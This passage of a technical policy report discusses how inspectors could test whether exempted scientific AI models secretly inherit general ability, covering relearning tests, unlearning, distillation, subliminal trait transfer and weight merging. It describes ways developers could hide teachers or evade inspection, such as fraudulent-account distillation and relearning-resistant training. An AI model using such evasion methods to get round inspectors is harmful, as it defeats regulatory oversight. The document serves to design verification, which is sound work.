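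Palit and colleagues also found a slower process that changes each old fact separately. These changes accumulate and eventually erase facts permanently. Either process could cause poor performance on English tasks after protein training, so testing the finished model's answers can't show whether the ability is gone.

### Forgetting that reverses

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge survives such a collapse. They invented biographies of 200,000 people, trained a model from random weights on 100,000 of them, and taught it to answer questions about those people. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 training steps.

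To check whether the model still had the knowledge, the researchers retrained copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Since the halves didn't overlap, a model that had lost the answers would have scored close to zero. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent for copies taken during the first 150 steps and 96 percent for copies taken at the end of training on the new people. The model had therefore kept almost all the answers, even though it no longer answered that kind of question correctly.

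Palit and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a general language model with about a billion weights. They trained it on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts were arbitrary details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered during the same training and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall of the old facts never recovered. They suggest that products of the same kind tend to have similar makers, so the shared shift keeps helping the model predict the makers and training never reverses it.

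They then edited the weights directly, subtracting the single strongest direction from the total change in each weight matrix. This brought back most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random direction of the same size did nothing. Protein training probably resembles the case of real products, because proteins share many patterns. If so, A could fail English tests indefinitely while most of its English remained in the weights. An inspector with both G and A could try the same edit, which requires no training, but these experiments covered only facts in one pre-trained model.

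### When forgetting is real

A model loses old knowledge when it has no room for new knowledge. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. They trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 tokens per weight, until it was almost full. It couldn't then learn Spanish well without getting worse at English, but a model of the same size trained on only 20 tokens per weight could.

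G's training compute gives an estimate of its tokens per weight, because training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. For the larger version of Evo 2, with 40 billion weights, this rule gives 2.2×10^24 FLOP, close to the 2.25×10^24 given earlier. If G has 100 billion weights, its 3×10^24 FLOP correspond to 5 trillion tokens, or 50 per weight. A's protein run adds 83 billion tokens, less than one per weight. G is therefore much closer to the model with spare room, and A's run was probably too short to fill it. This is only a rough guide, because G is thousands of times larger than the models in the experiment.

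How much a model forgets also depends on how the developer trains it. Marek and colleagues found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires more training steps. They also found that developers can nearly eliminate forgetting by penalising the model whenever its predictions change on its old kind of data, which the model can generate itself. When they used this method to train a Llama model with a billion weights on a language for designing computer chips, its general knowledge scores barely fell.

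A's developer could use the same penalty to preserve G's English during the protein run. The text used for the penalty would come from G and might never appear in the protein files that an inspector checks. A declaration of training data should therefore include any data used to preserve the model's old predictions.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

An inspector needs a way to distinguish knowledge hidden in the weights from knowledge that was never there. Most of the evidence comes from research on unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose dangerous knowledge.

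Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3, a general model with 8 billion weights. They chose the facts to be unlearned, such as the years of historical events, so that knowing some wouldn't help anyone guess the others. They split these facts into five groups, retrained the model on four (628 questions), and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). For knowledge from pre-training, accuracy returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

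They also checked that retraining didn't teach the answers. After the same retraining, a model that had not previously been trained on a set of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent on them, compared with about 25 percent for guessing.

The result didn't hold for facts the model had learned in a short fine-tuning run. After two of the three unlearning methods, less than 35 percent of the accuracy on those facts came back. But A's English comes from G's pre-training, so the first result is more relevant. However, a long protein run makes many more updates than unlearning usually does, and might erase more.

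In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing topic, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had learned the topic and then had it suppressed by the best available methods.

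A second experiment trained the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. This quickly restored the suppressed models' biological knowledge but had no effect on the filtered models. An inspector should look for this kind of recovery, because knowledge that returns after training on unrelated text must already have been in the weights.

The filtered models could still answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They lacked the facts but kept the general ability to read and reason, which is the ability a moratorium concerns. Applicant D's model should lack both the facts and that ability.

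Newer results show that the gap between hidden and missing knowledge depends on how developers filter the data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion weights on medical text. A model trained on data with individual medical words removed needed 13 times as many tokens to reach normal performance as an unlearned model did. A model trained on data with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many, perhaps because many medical words remained in the other documents.

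*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows that developers can make a model learn a subject more slowly than a model never trained on it. The method repeatedly pushes a model away from medical knowledge during pre-training. At about a billion weights, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the prediction error of a normal model, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained only on filtered data and 0.15 million for one that also underwent unlearning afterwards.

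These token counts are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, mainly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. Prediction of medical text is easy to improve in a model that already reads English. A test of general ability should measure both text prediction and factual knowledge.

### A relearning test

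A relearning test briefly trains a copy of the applicant's model on general data and compares its learning speed with that of a control model. Deeb and Roger warn that relearning time means little without a reliable baseline, because no one can say whether 1,000 steps is fast or slow. For an exemption, a suitable control has the same design and size as the applicant's model and is trained on the same scientific data, but starts from random weights.

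An inspector could run the test as follows.

1. Give the applicant's model and the controls the same English vocabulary if they don't already have one.
2. Train each on the same mixture of web text, books and computer code. Remove documents that contain the answers to a set of factual questions.
3. Repeat the training with several learning rates and count the result from the fastest run for each model.
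4. Record how many tokens each model needs to reach a fixed loss on general text that it hasn't seen.
5. Partway through, ask every model the factual questions.

Trying several learning rates matters because a model can seem to resist at one rate and learn quickly at another. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested could prevent relearning once the researchers had tried enough rates.

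The main result is a ratio:

R = tokens needed by the control ÷ tokens needed by the applicant's model.

R should be close to 1 if the applicant's model started from random weights, and well above 1 if it has kept much of a general model.

### Why a random network is the wrong control

A random network would take much less compute to use as a control, because it wouldn't need training on scientific data first. But almost any structured data can teach a model something useful for language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on patterns in small grids whose cells change according to simple rules. The patterns contained no words, yet when the models then trained on language, they reached the final performance of models that started from random weights up to 1.6 times as fast.

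Training on genomes may have a similar effect. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, gave Evo 2 symbolic puzzles with worked examples in the prompt. Evo 2 improved steadily as they added examples, much as language models do. A model trained only on scientific data could therefore look as if it descended from a general-purpose model when compared with a random network.

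Scientific training can also make a model worse at language-like tasks. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021), a model pre-trained on proteins scored about 11 percentage points lower on one such task than a model of the same design trained from scratch. If protein data had a similar effect on A, comparing A with a random network would understate what A inherited from G. Because scientific training can raise or lower scores, the inspector has to measure its effect with a scientific control.

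The control's training data must closely match that of the model being inspected. For GPT-4b micro, it would have to include the same biological text, because a model can legitimately learn some English from that text. If the control were trained only on protein sequences, the inspector would mistake this English for something inherited from GPT-4o.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An inspector tests A and D, each with 100 billion weights, against three protein models of the same size trained from scratch. After training on 0.3 billion tokens of general text, each model also answers 400 four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would give about 100 correct answers.

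| Model | Tokens to reach the target loss | R | Correct answers out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three controls | 8, 9 and 10 billion (average 9 billion) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 96 to 109 |
| Random network | 12 billion | 0.75 | 101 |
| A | 0.3 billion | 30 | 251 |
| D | 8.5 billion | 1.06 | 104 |

A learned 30 times as fast as the average control and contained facts that weren't in the training text. D behaved like the controls. If the inspector had divided the random network's 12 billion tokens by D's 8.5 billion, the resulting ratio of 1.4 could have looked like a sign that D descended from a general model.

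The comparison with the controls matters for the factual questions too, because models can score above chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on one widely used biology test.

The value of R at which an inspector should reject an application depends on how much honest models vary. Suppose the inspector rejects any model that learns faster than every control. With three controls, an honest model that is statistically just like them has a one in four chance of being the fastest and so being rejected. With 19 controls, the risk falls to one in 20. A higher cut-off, such as R = 3, would also reduce the risk, but three controls are too few to estimate by how much.

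Training a new control for A would mean repeating the protein run, which takes five weeks on the sixteen chips described earlier. The relearning run of 9 billion tokens would then take 5.4×10^21 FLOP, or about four more days. A regulator could avoid most of this work by keeping a library of models trained from scratch for each common field and size. A itself would reach the target in about three hours per learning rate, and its developer could do the same just as quickly after getting the exemption. Since the test produces models with general abilities, the inspector should delete the trained copies afterwards.

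### How to read a low ratio

A high ratio together with a high score on the factual questions is strong evidence of a general ancestor, provided the controls match. But a ratio near 1 doesn't rule one out, because developers can train a model to resist relearning, as Glarou and Jaggi did with their slow learners. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that models with identical behaviour can relearn at different speeds.

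The factual questions help with this problem because they measure which knowledge the model recovers as well as how fast it does so. Deeb and Roger recovered facts even from a model that another group had trained to resist fine-tuning, after trying enough settings. They caution that their test could miss remaining knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different part of the model. An applicant with a low ratio would still need to prove that its run began from random weights, and the inspector would need training records to check this.

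None of these experiments used a general model that had later been trained on proteins for a long time. Before relying on the test, a regulator should try it on models with known histories, for example by training an open general model on proteins for different lengths of time. This would show how quickly R falls as real forgetting sets in.

### Models that inherit only some of their weights

An applicant can also take some weights from a general model and start the rest at random. The simplest case is a change of vocabulary. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A developer who switches from English words to amino acids may replace most of these embeddings and leave the other layers unchanged.

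*HerBERT* (2021), a project to build a Polish language model, gave a multilingual model a new Polish vocabulary. Much of the model's ability survived the change: it scored 83.15 on a set of Polish tasks, compared with 88.82 for the original and 58.15 for a random network. The test's first step gives every model the same English vocabulary, but this doesn't prevent an inspector from finding inherited ability in the other layers.

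Some layers pass on more than others. In the cellular automata experiments, Lee and colleagues replaced the embeddings before language training and still got the speed-up. They traced most of it to the attention layers, which let a model combine information from different positions in its input. The layers between the attention layers seemed to help only when the old and new data were similar.

Even a few weights from a smaller model can help a larger one. *Procedural Core* (2026) used a compact set of trained weights to start a larger language model with 12 blocks of layers. After 2 billion tokens of training, the model's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty in its predictions, was about 4 percent lower than with a random start. So an inspector can't rule out inheritance just because no known general model is the same size as the applicant's.

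Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the bottom layers, those closest to the input, raised accuracy on old tasks from 11 percent to 44 percent, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22 percent. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), models with frozen layers pretrained on language outperformed models with frozen random layers on tasks unrelated to language, and learned those tasks faster.

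A frozen part can also be a whole encoder, like those that led South Korea to exclude Naver. In biology, the encoder might be a language model that turns gene descriptions into numbers for a cell model. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) studies combinations of language models with scGPT, a model pre-trained on more than 33 million cells. A data-domain exemption could cover scGPT on its own, but the attached language model has learned from ordinary text.

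The relearning test is less reliable for partial inheritance. Suppose, in the invented example, that another applicant had copied only G's attention layers and reached the target after 5 billion tokens. Its ratio would be 1.8, which is outside the range of the three controls, but training on a scientific data set slightly different from theirs might produce the same ratio.

To find out where an advantage comes from, the inspector could reset one group of layers at a time to random numbers, in both the applicant's model and the controls, and repeat the test. If resetting the attention layers brought the ratio down from 1.8 to about 1, those layers would be the likely source. An attached encoder needs a separate test, because the rest of the model may use only a fraction of what the encoder can do. The inspector could add a small trainable output layer to the encoder and compare how well it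 does on general tasks with an encoder trained only on scientific data.

Each of these tests adds days of computing, so it makes sense to begin with a more detailed declaration. The applicant should state on the form where the starting weights of each part came from, including parts it never trained, with separate lines for the embeddings, each group of layers and every attached encoder.

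## Checking for teacher models and machine-generated training data

Applicant B could truthfully write "random" on every line of that form. None of B's weights came from G, but G generated every protein record that B trained on. The form therefore also needs questions about teacher models. Some ways of using a teacher are obvious from the list of training data, but others don't show up there at all.

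### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In the original form of distillation, the developer trains the student to give each possible next token the same probability as the teacher does. For one position in a sequence, the usual loss is

L = Σ p_T(c) × ln[p_T(c) / p_S(c)].

The sum runs over every possible token c, where p_T(c) is the teacher's probability for that token and p_S(c) is the student's. The loss is zero when the two models' probabilities match exactly.

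Suppose only three amino acids are possible at some position.

| | Leucine | Isoleucine | Tryptophan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Student's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The loss is

0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.12.

The gradient for each of the student's scores is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.20 for leucine, 0.05 for isoleucine and 0.15 for tryptophan. Training moves the scores the opposite way, so leucine rises and tryptophan falls three times as much as isoleucine. If the student had trained on a measured sequence with leucine at this position, the target probabilities would have been 1, 0 and 0, and the gradients −0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Isoleucine would then have fallen more than tryptophan, although isoleucine is chemically much closer to leucine. The teacher's probabilities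 contain information about plausible substitutes that a single measured sequence lacks.

Developers often divide the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the unlikely options count for more in training.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, measured how much can leak this way. They trained a teacher model on random points on a plane, each randomly assigned one of three labels, so it could only memorise them. They then trained student models on 60 percent of the points and tested them on the rest. Students trained on the labels alone scored about 30 percent, no better than guessing, while those trained on the teacher's probabilities scored about 50 percent.

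A teacher model doesn't have to generate any of the training data. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) notes that the developers of Gemini and Qwen use this method.

A list of data sources reveals probability matching only if the developer saved the teacher's probabilities in a file and listed it. On-policy distillation needs no such file, so an applicant could list only the measured protein fragments used as prompts, and the list would be complete without revealing the teacher. The training code is more useful to an inspector because the loss contains the teacher's probabilities, p_T, so the code has to load the teacher model, send requests to it or read its saved probabilities.

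### Training on generated sequences

B's developer used a simpler method, training B only on G's finished records. These records still reflect G's probabilities, though less directly. If G picks leucine 70 percent of the time in some context, about 70 percent of the matching records have leucine there, and a student model trained on enough of them learns that probability.

*The Augmented Image Prior* (Asano and Saeed, 2021) gives an idea of how much accuracy a student loses when it gets less information from its teacher. Asano and Saeed trained a student from random weights to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using a teacher's judgments of patches cut from a single picture. The student reached 69 percent accuracy by matching the teacher's probabilities, and 43.8 percent when it received only the teacher's top category for each patch.

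B's data set is much larger. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, so if G has 100 billion weights, 10^22 FLOP is enough to generate about 50 billion tokens, or 125 million proteins of 400 amino acids each.

An honest list of sources would include G, but a list of data types alone would be just as true of D. The form should therefore record who or what produced each file, as well as what the file contains.

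### Labels, filters and scores

A developer can also train on real measurements and use a general model only to judge them. G could read a million papers and attach a label such as "membrane transporter" to each measured sequence, or discard sequences that look unreliable. It could also score the student's own designs, and the developer could then train the student to produce designs that score higher.

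Filtering is the hardest of these to detect, because every remaining record came from a laboratory. The filtered data can still carry a teacher's bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing set of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. The method gives the teacher an instruction, such as to love owls, measures how much this shifts the teacher's probabilities toward the preferred answer in each pair, and keeps the pairs with the largest shift. A student trained on those pairs can acquire the bias, even though the teacher wrote none of the answers.

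Scores can have the same effect. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge changed a student's behaviour just by marking which of two answers was better. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's hidden trait passed to a student that trained only on its own outputs, which the judge had scored once each.

Each decision to keep or drop a record carries at most one bit, so using G to filter 100 million proteins could pass on at most 100 million bits. That is at most 0.05 percent of the 200 to 400 billion bits G can store, by the earlier estimate of 2 to 4 bits per weight. It is easily enough to transmit a preference, but not most of what G has learned. The same calculation doesn't rule out a much larger transfer through generated data, since 50 billion amino-acid letters could hold more than 200 billion bits.

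A list of data sources would not show whether a model was used as a filter or judge. It would show machine-written labels only if it listed the source of the labels separately from that of the sequences.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student model can acquire a trait from data unrelated to that trait. B might therefore learn things unrelated to proteins, even though its records contain only amino acids.

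Researchers began with a general language model and made it a teacher by adding an instruction such as "You love owls." They prompted the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When they prompted this student to name its favourite animal, it often answered with the owl. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Teachers could also pass on harmful behaviour.

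The effect largely disappeared when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across replies, which suggests the signal depended on the order of the numbers and their match to the prompts. It also disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, for example with GPT-4.1 as teacher and a Qwen model as student.

The other main experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights and trained only on images of pure noise, learning to match just the teacher's three spare outputs.

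Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students recognised 55 percent of digits on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the digit result. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by small amounts, listed in d. Let J list how sensitive one output is to each weight. The teacher's output then changes by about J·d, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists.

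The student now takes one training step to imitate that output. It has the same starting weights, so it has the same sensitivities, and with a learning rate η its weights change by

s = η (J·d) J.

Multiplying this change by the teacher's gives

s·d = η (J·d)².

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the training input was. For example, if a network has two weights and d = (0.3, 0.1), J = (1, −1) and η = 0.5, then J·d is 0.2, the student's change s is (0.1, −0.1), and s·d is 0.02. The second weight moved the wrong way, but the overall step still went partly in the teacher's direction. If d came from one step of training on digits, the student's step also reduces the error on digits, or at least doesn't increase it.

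A student with different starting weights has different sensitivities. The product is then no longer a square and can have either sign.

The proof covers only one small step, so Kitkana and Arora checked every step of a full training run. In 78 percent of the steps, the student's gradient pointed slightly toward better digit recognition. When they removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student matched the spare outputs just as well. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extended the mathematics to many steps and confirmed that, in the digit experiment, the effect requires the teacher and student to share starting weights.

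B's developer could exploit this without using any trained weights. In the digit experiment, the shared starting weights were random. If B had G's design and started from the same random weights as G, it would meet both a requirement for random starting weights and the theorem's main condition. The proof covers only one training step, so it is little guide to a run as long as B's, but the regulator could easily take the precaution of choosing the seed, the number from which a computer generates random weights.

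### What later work has changed

Some follow-up studies questioned whether the effect was robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. Wolves appeared in 50 percent of one student model's answers when the prompt opened with the same standard text as in training, but in only 13 percent when it didn't.

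Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each setting and showed in November 2026 that almost anything that restrains the student's training strengthens the effect, so LoRA itself isn't the cause. With about 26,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student that trained all its weights named the cat 3 percent of the time, while one with the smallest possible LoRA named it 87 percent of the time. Training all the weights also produced the effect, but needed far more data. More varied data strengthened the effect too. This is relevant to B, which has 125 million records.

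Other studies found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits even when the two didn't start from the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students were affected, and the animal's probability rose by a median of 35 percentage points among them. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19 percent were affected, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

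A preference transfers more easily between different base models when the teacher writes ordinary prose, even after filters have removed every mention of the preference. But Feng and colleagues cite later work that found faint traces of the preference in such text, which people and language models could often identify. Number lists can't contain such hints of an opinion, and they produced only weak transfer between different base models.

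The students in these language experiments had learned language before learning from the teacher, so they already had a concept of an owl or a cat, whereas B begins with no concepts. The closest evidence on this point comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo, who ran on-policy distillation on students from different stages of their original 143,000-step training. Students from step 2,000 acquired almost no preference, even from teachers with a strong one. In another test, a small model passed its preference to a larger one mainly through the probabilities of animal names. Almost none of the preference passed once the researchers removed those names from the loss, and a student whose only tokens are amino acids has no such names to match.

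### From traits to skills

The more important finding for an exemption is that skills, and not only preferences such as a fondness for owls, can pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task no model could have met before. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary requests, and the researchers removed every digit and every word connected with the task. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities on this text explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for a simple linear formula. A student that trained on the text alone explained none of the variation.

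Training on a teacher's text alone was enough to improve a skill the student already partly had. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 60 percent.

In both experiments, the student began as a copy of the teacher's base model. When the researchers tried the letter-counting experiment with a student from a different base model, the student scored 9.5 percent, about the same as its control at 9.3 percent. Direct training raised that model's score to 81 percent, so it could learn to count letters.

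### What a fresh student left behind

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether distillation copies abilities that a teacher has but no longer shows. They started with a model of 100 million weights, trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained it to suppress its Korean, then used English and Korean text to distill it into a student that started with random weights. Finally, they trained the student on Korean for up to 500 steps at ten learning rates and looked at the fastest result.

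The student learned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on English. The student's training data included plenty of Korean text, but the teacher's probabilities for that text were of little use. The pattern was similar in a 300-million-weight model in which multiplication and division had been suppressed, although one of the three suppression methods worked less well there.

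A companion experiment shows how much the starting weights matter. The researchers trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had only learned English. Their outputs became almost indistinguishable, but the imitator still relearned Korean quickly. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same English model did not learn Korean quickly.

They also tried starting weights between the two extremes, by shrinking the teacher's weights and adding random noise. The more they damaged the teacher's weights, the more slowly the model relearned what the teacher had suppressed. So an applicant who declares "random" starting weights should confirm that the weights are wholly random, because a noisy copy of G would keep some of its abilities.

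These results are reassuring about B but not conclusive. The models were tiny compared with G, and their teachers had actively suppressed the ability in question. G hasn't suppressed its English; it just wasn't prompted for any, and some of what it learned from text may have shaped the protein sequences it generated.

### What has been shown about general ability

Distillation can give a fresh student broad abilities when the training signal covers them. Asano and Saeed's student learned 1,000 categories from patches of one picture that contained almost none of them, but the teacher scored every patch on all 1,000, so the training signal included every category. The choice of picture also affected accuracy. On a test with 100 categories, patches from a picture of animals gave 66 percent accuracy, compared with 19.5 percent for patches of random noise. *Teacher Supervision over Representation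 Equivalence Classes* (2026) similarly argues that distillation copies a teacher's outputs only within the range that the training data cover.

G's vocabulary includes English words, and after a protein fragment G assigns each of them a tiny probability. A student trained to match G's probabilities across the whole vocabulary therefore receives a signal about English from every amino acid. The developer can remove that signal by keeping only the probabilities of the twenty amino acids.

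The table gives the results of these experiments. Most of the students with different starting weights had already learned language, so their results are only a rough guide to B.

| What passes from teacher to student | Student starts from the teacher's weights | Student has different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| A preference, through unrelated data | Shown repeatedly, often strong | Shown, usually much weaker, and almost absent in barely trained students |
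| A narrow skill, through unrelated data | Shown in part by Dubiński and colleagues | No transfer in their one test |
| An ability that the training signal covers | Shown by Tang and Yang | Shown by Asano and Saeed |
| General ability, through data from one scientific field | Not tested | Not tested |

Even when the signal covers an ability, some things transfer better than others. Tang and Yang taught their student models some invented facts and tested two kinds of transfer. After on-policy distillation, the students combined familiar facts in a new multi-step pattern 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for controls, but recalled only 13 percent of the facts that were new to them. A different loss, which penalises the student more for missing answers the teacher considers likely, restored much of the transfer of facts. An examiner who tested B only on facts could therefore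 miss a gain in reasoning.

The bottom row concerns B. The evidence suggests that little of G's general ability would reach a student that starts from unrelated random weights and sees only amino-acid letters. But this is an inference from small experiments, and a regulator would have to test it before relying on it.

### General and narrow teachers

A ban on all machine-generated data would avoid the uncertainty, but it would exclude some of the best scientific models, such as AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes how the researchers first trained a model on laboratory-measured structures. They then used that model to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. Finally, they trained the same design again from scratch on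 a mixture of measured and predicted structures.

AlphaFold therefore had a teacher model, but the teacher was trained only on protein data, so it had no software-writing ability to pass on.

A teacher's outputs don't reliably show whether it is narrow. Applicant A's model and OpenAI's GPT-4b micro both generate protein sequences, for example, but each began as a general model, so neither would be a narrow teacher. To address this, a drafter could write, "A model may learn from another model's outputs, labels or scores only if that other model would itself qualify for this exemption." AlphaFold's teacher would qualify, but G and A wouldn't. The inspector would follow the chain of teachers back until every model in it had started from random weights and trained on measurements.

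This clause would burden honest applicants too. Public databases hold predicted structures and automatic labels alongside measurements, so D's developer might have trained on a model's output without realising it. A list of approved databases, with the models whose output each one contains, would save every applicant from investigating the same files.

### Undeclared teachers

All this assumes that the applicant names its teachers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers who allegedly worked hard to hide one. The company accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training their models on the outputs of its model Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek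 for over 150,000.

The accusation comes from a competitor and rests mainly on account records that outsiders can't inspect. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, placed it in a long dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. But the methods Anthropic describes are plausible and would be hard to find in an applicant's files. Anthropic says resellers spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with those of ordinary customers. DeepSeek allegedly also asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, which would let it use Claude as a judge in training without any of Claude's text appearing in the training data.

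An applicant for an exemption would have a similar motive to hide a general teacher. At an average of 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would produce 16 billion tokens, about a third of B's data set. An applicant could therefore obtain B's records on a comparable scale without owning G or running it on its own chips, and its computing logs would show only B's training. Anthropic identified the laboratories through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data. The company that runs the teacher has this evidence and the student's regulator doesn't, so the regulator would need the power to request it.

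### Questions for Applicant B

An examiner could settle most of B's case with seven questions.

1. Which records did laboratories measure, and which did a model write? For each measured record, the applicant should give an identifier that the examiner can look up in a public archive. The examiner should treat records without one as generated until the applicant shows otherwise.
2. Which model wrote the generated records, and how did that model get its own weights and data? A teacher like AlphaFold's would clear B. "G, a general language model" would end the application under a rule that requires every teacher to qualify.
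3. Did any other model run during B's training, or supply probabilities for it? Complete training code with no second model, no outside requests and no probability files would support a "no". If B matched a teacher's probabilities, the code should also show which tokens they covered.
4. Who or what labelled, selected and scored the data? A short program with a fixed rule, such as removing sequences that are more than 90 percent identical, is a good answer because the examiner can run it again. "An AI model checked the quality" leads back to question 2.
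5. Do the records contain anything besides amino-acid letters? Notes on a protein's function would be English text written by G, and B could learn language from them directly. The examiner can check this by counting the characters in every file.
6. Where did B's random starting weights come from? The best answer is a seed that the regulator chose. Otherwise, the applicant should supply the seed and the program, so that the examiner can recreate the starting weights and check that G didn't begin from them.
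7. Does B learn general text faster than a suitable control? The control should start from different random weights and train on the same number of records from a narrow teacher, such as D. Both models would then have learned from generated proteins, and a ratio well above 1 would point to G.

B's developer has to answer "G" to the second question. If the rule requires every teacher to qualify, B fails at this question, even if it can't read English. If the rule requires only that no general ability reached the student, B could still pass, provided the records contain only amino acids, the starting weights are unrelated to G's, and the ratio in the relearning test is close to 1.

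## Checking for merging and other changes after training

The checks on A and B look for training that involved G. Applicant C's last step was arithmetic on two finished weight files, which needed no data and almost no computing. A developer could do it just as easily the day after an inspector approves a model.

### The arithmetic of merging

Many merging methods begin with a subtraction. When a developer fine-tunes a model, the difference between the new weights and the old ones is a list of changes called a task vector:

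τ = fine-tuned weights − original weights.

The developer can add this list to another model that has the same layout of weights:

new weights = other model's weights + λτ.

The number λ sets the strength of the change. Developers usually choose it by trying several values on test questions.

Here is the calculation for three of G's weights, with invented numbers.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
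|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| A (G after protein training) | 0.83 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| G after chat tuning | 0.78 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Chat task vector | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| A plus the chat task vector, with λ = 1 | 0.81 | −0.25 | 0.46 |
| C (the average of A and chat-tuned G) | 0.805 | −0.275 | 0.48 |

C has half of each set of changes. Adding the whole task vector to A would keep both sets in full, so C's developer could probably have used the same two files and a copy of G to make a better chatbot than C.

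### Results with related models

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) tested merging on CLIP, a family of general image models. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP on eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs and sorting satellite photographs. When they added the task vectors for two tasks to the original model, the result kept 98.9 percent of the fine-tuned copies' accuracy on average. With all eight vectors, the best model kept 91.2 percent.

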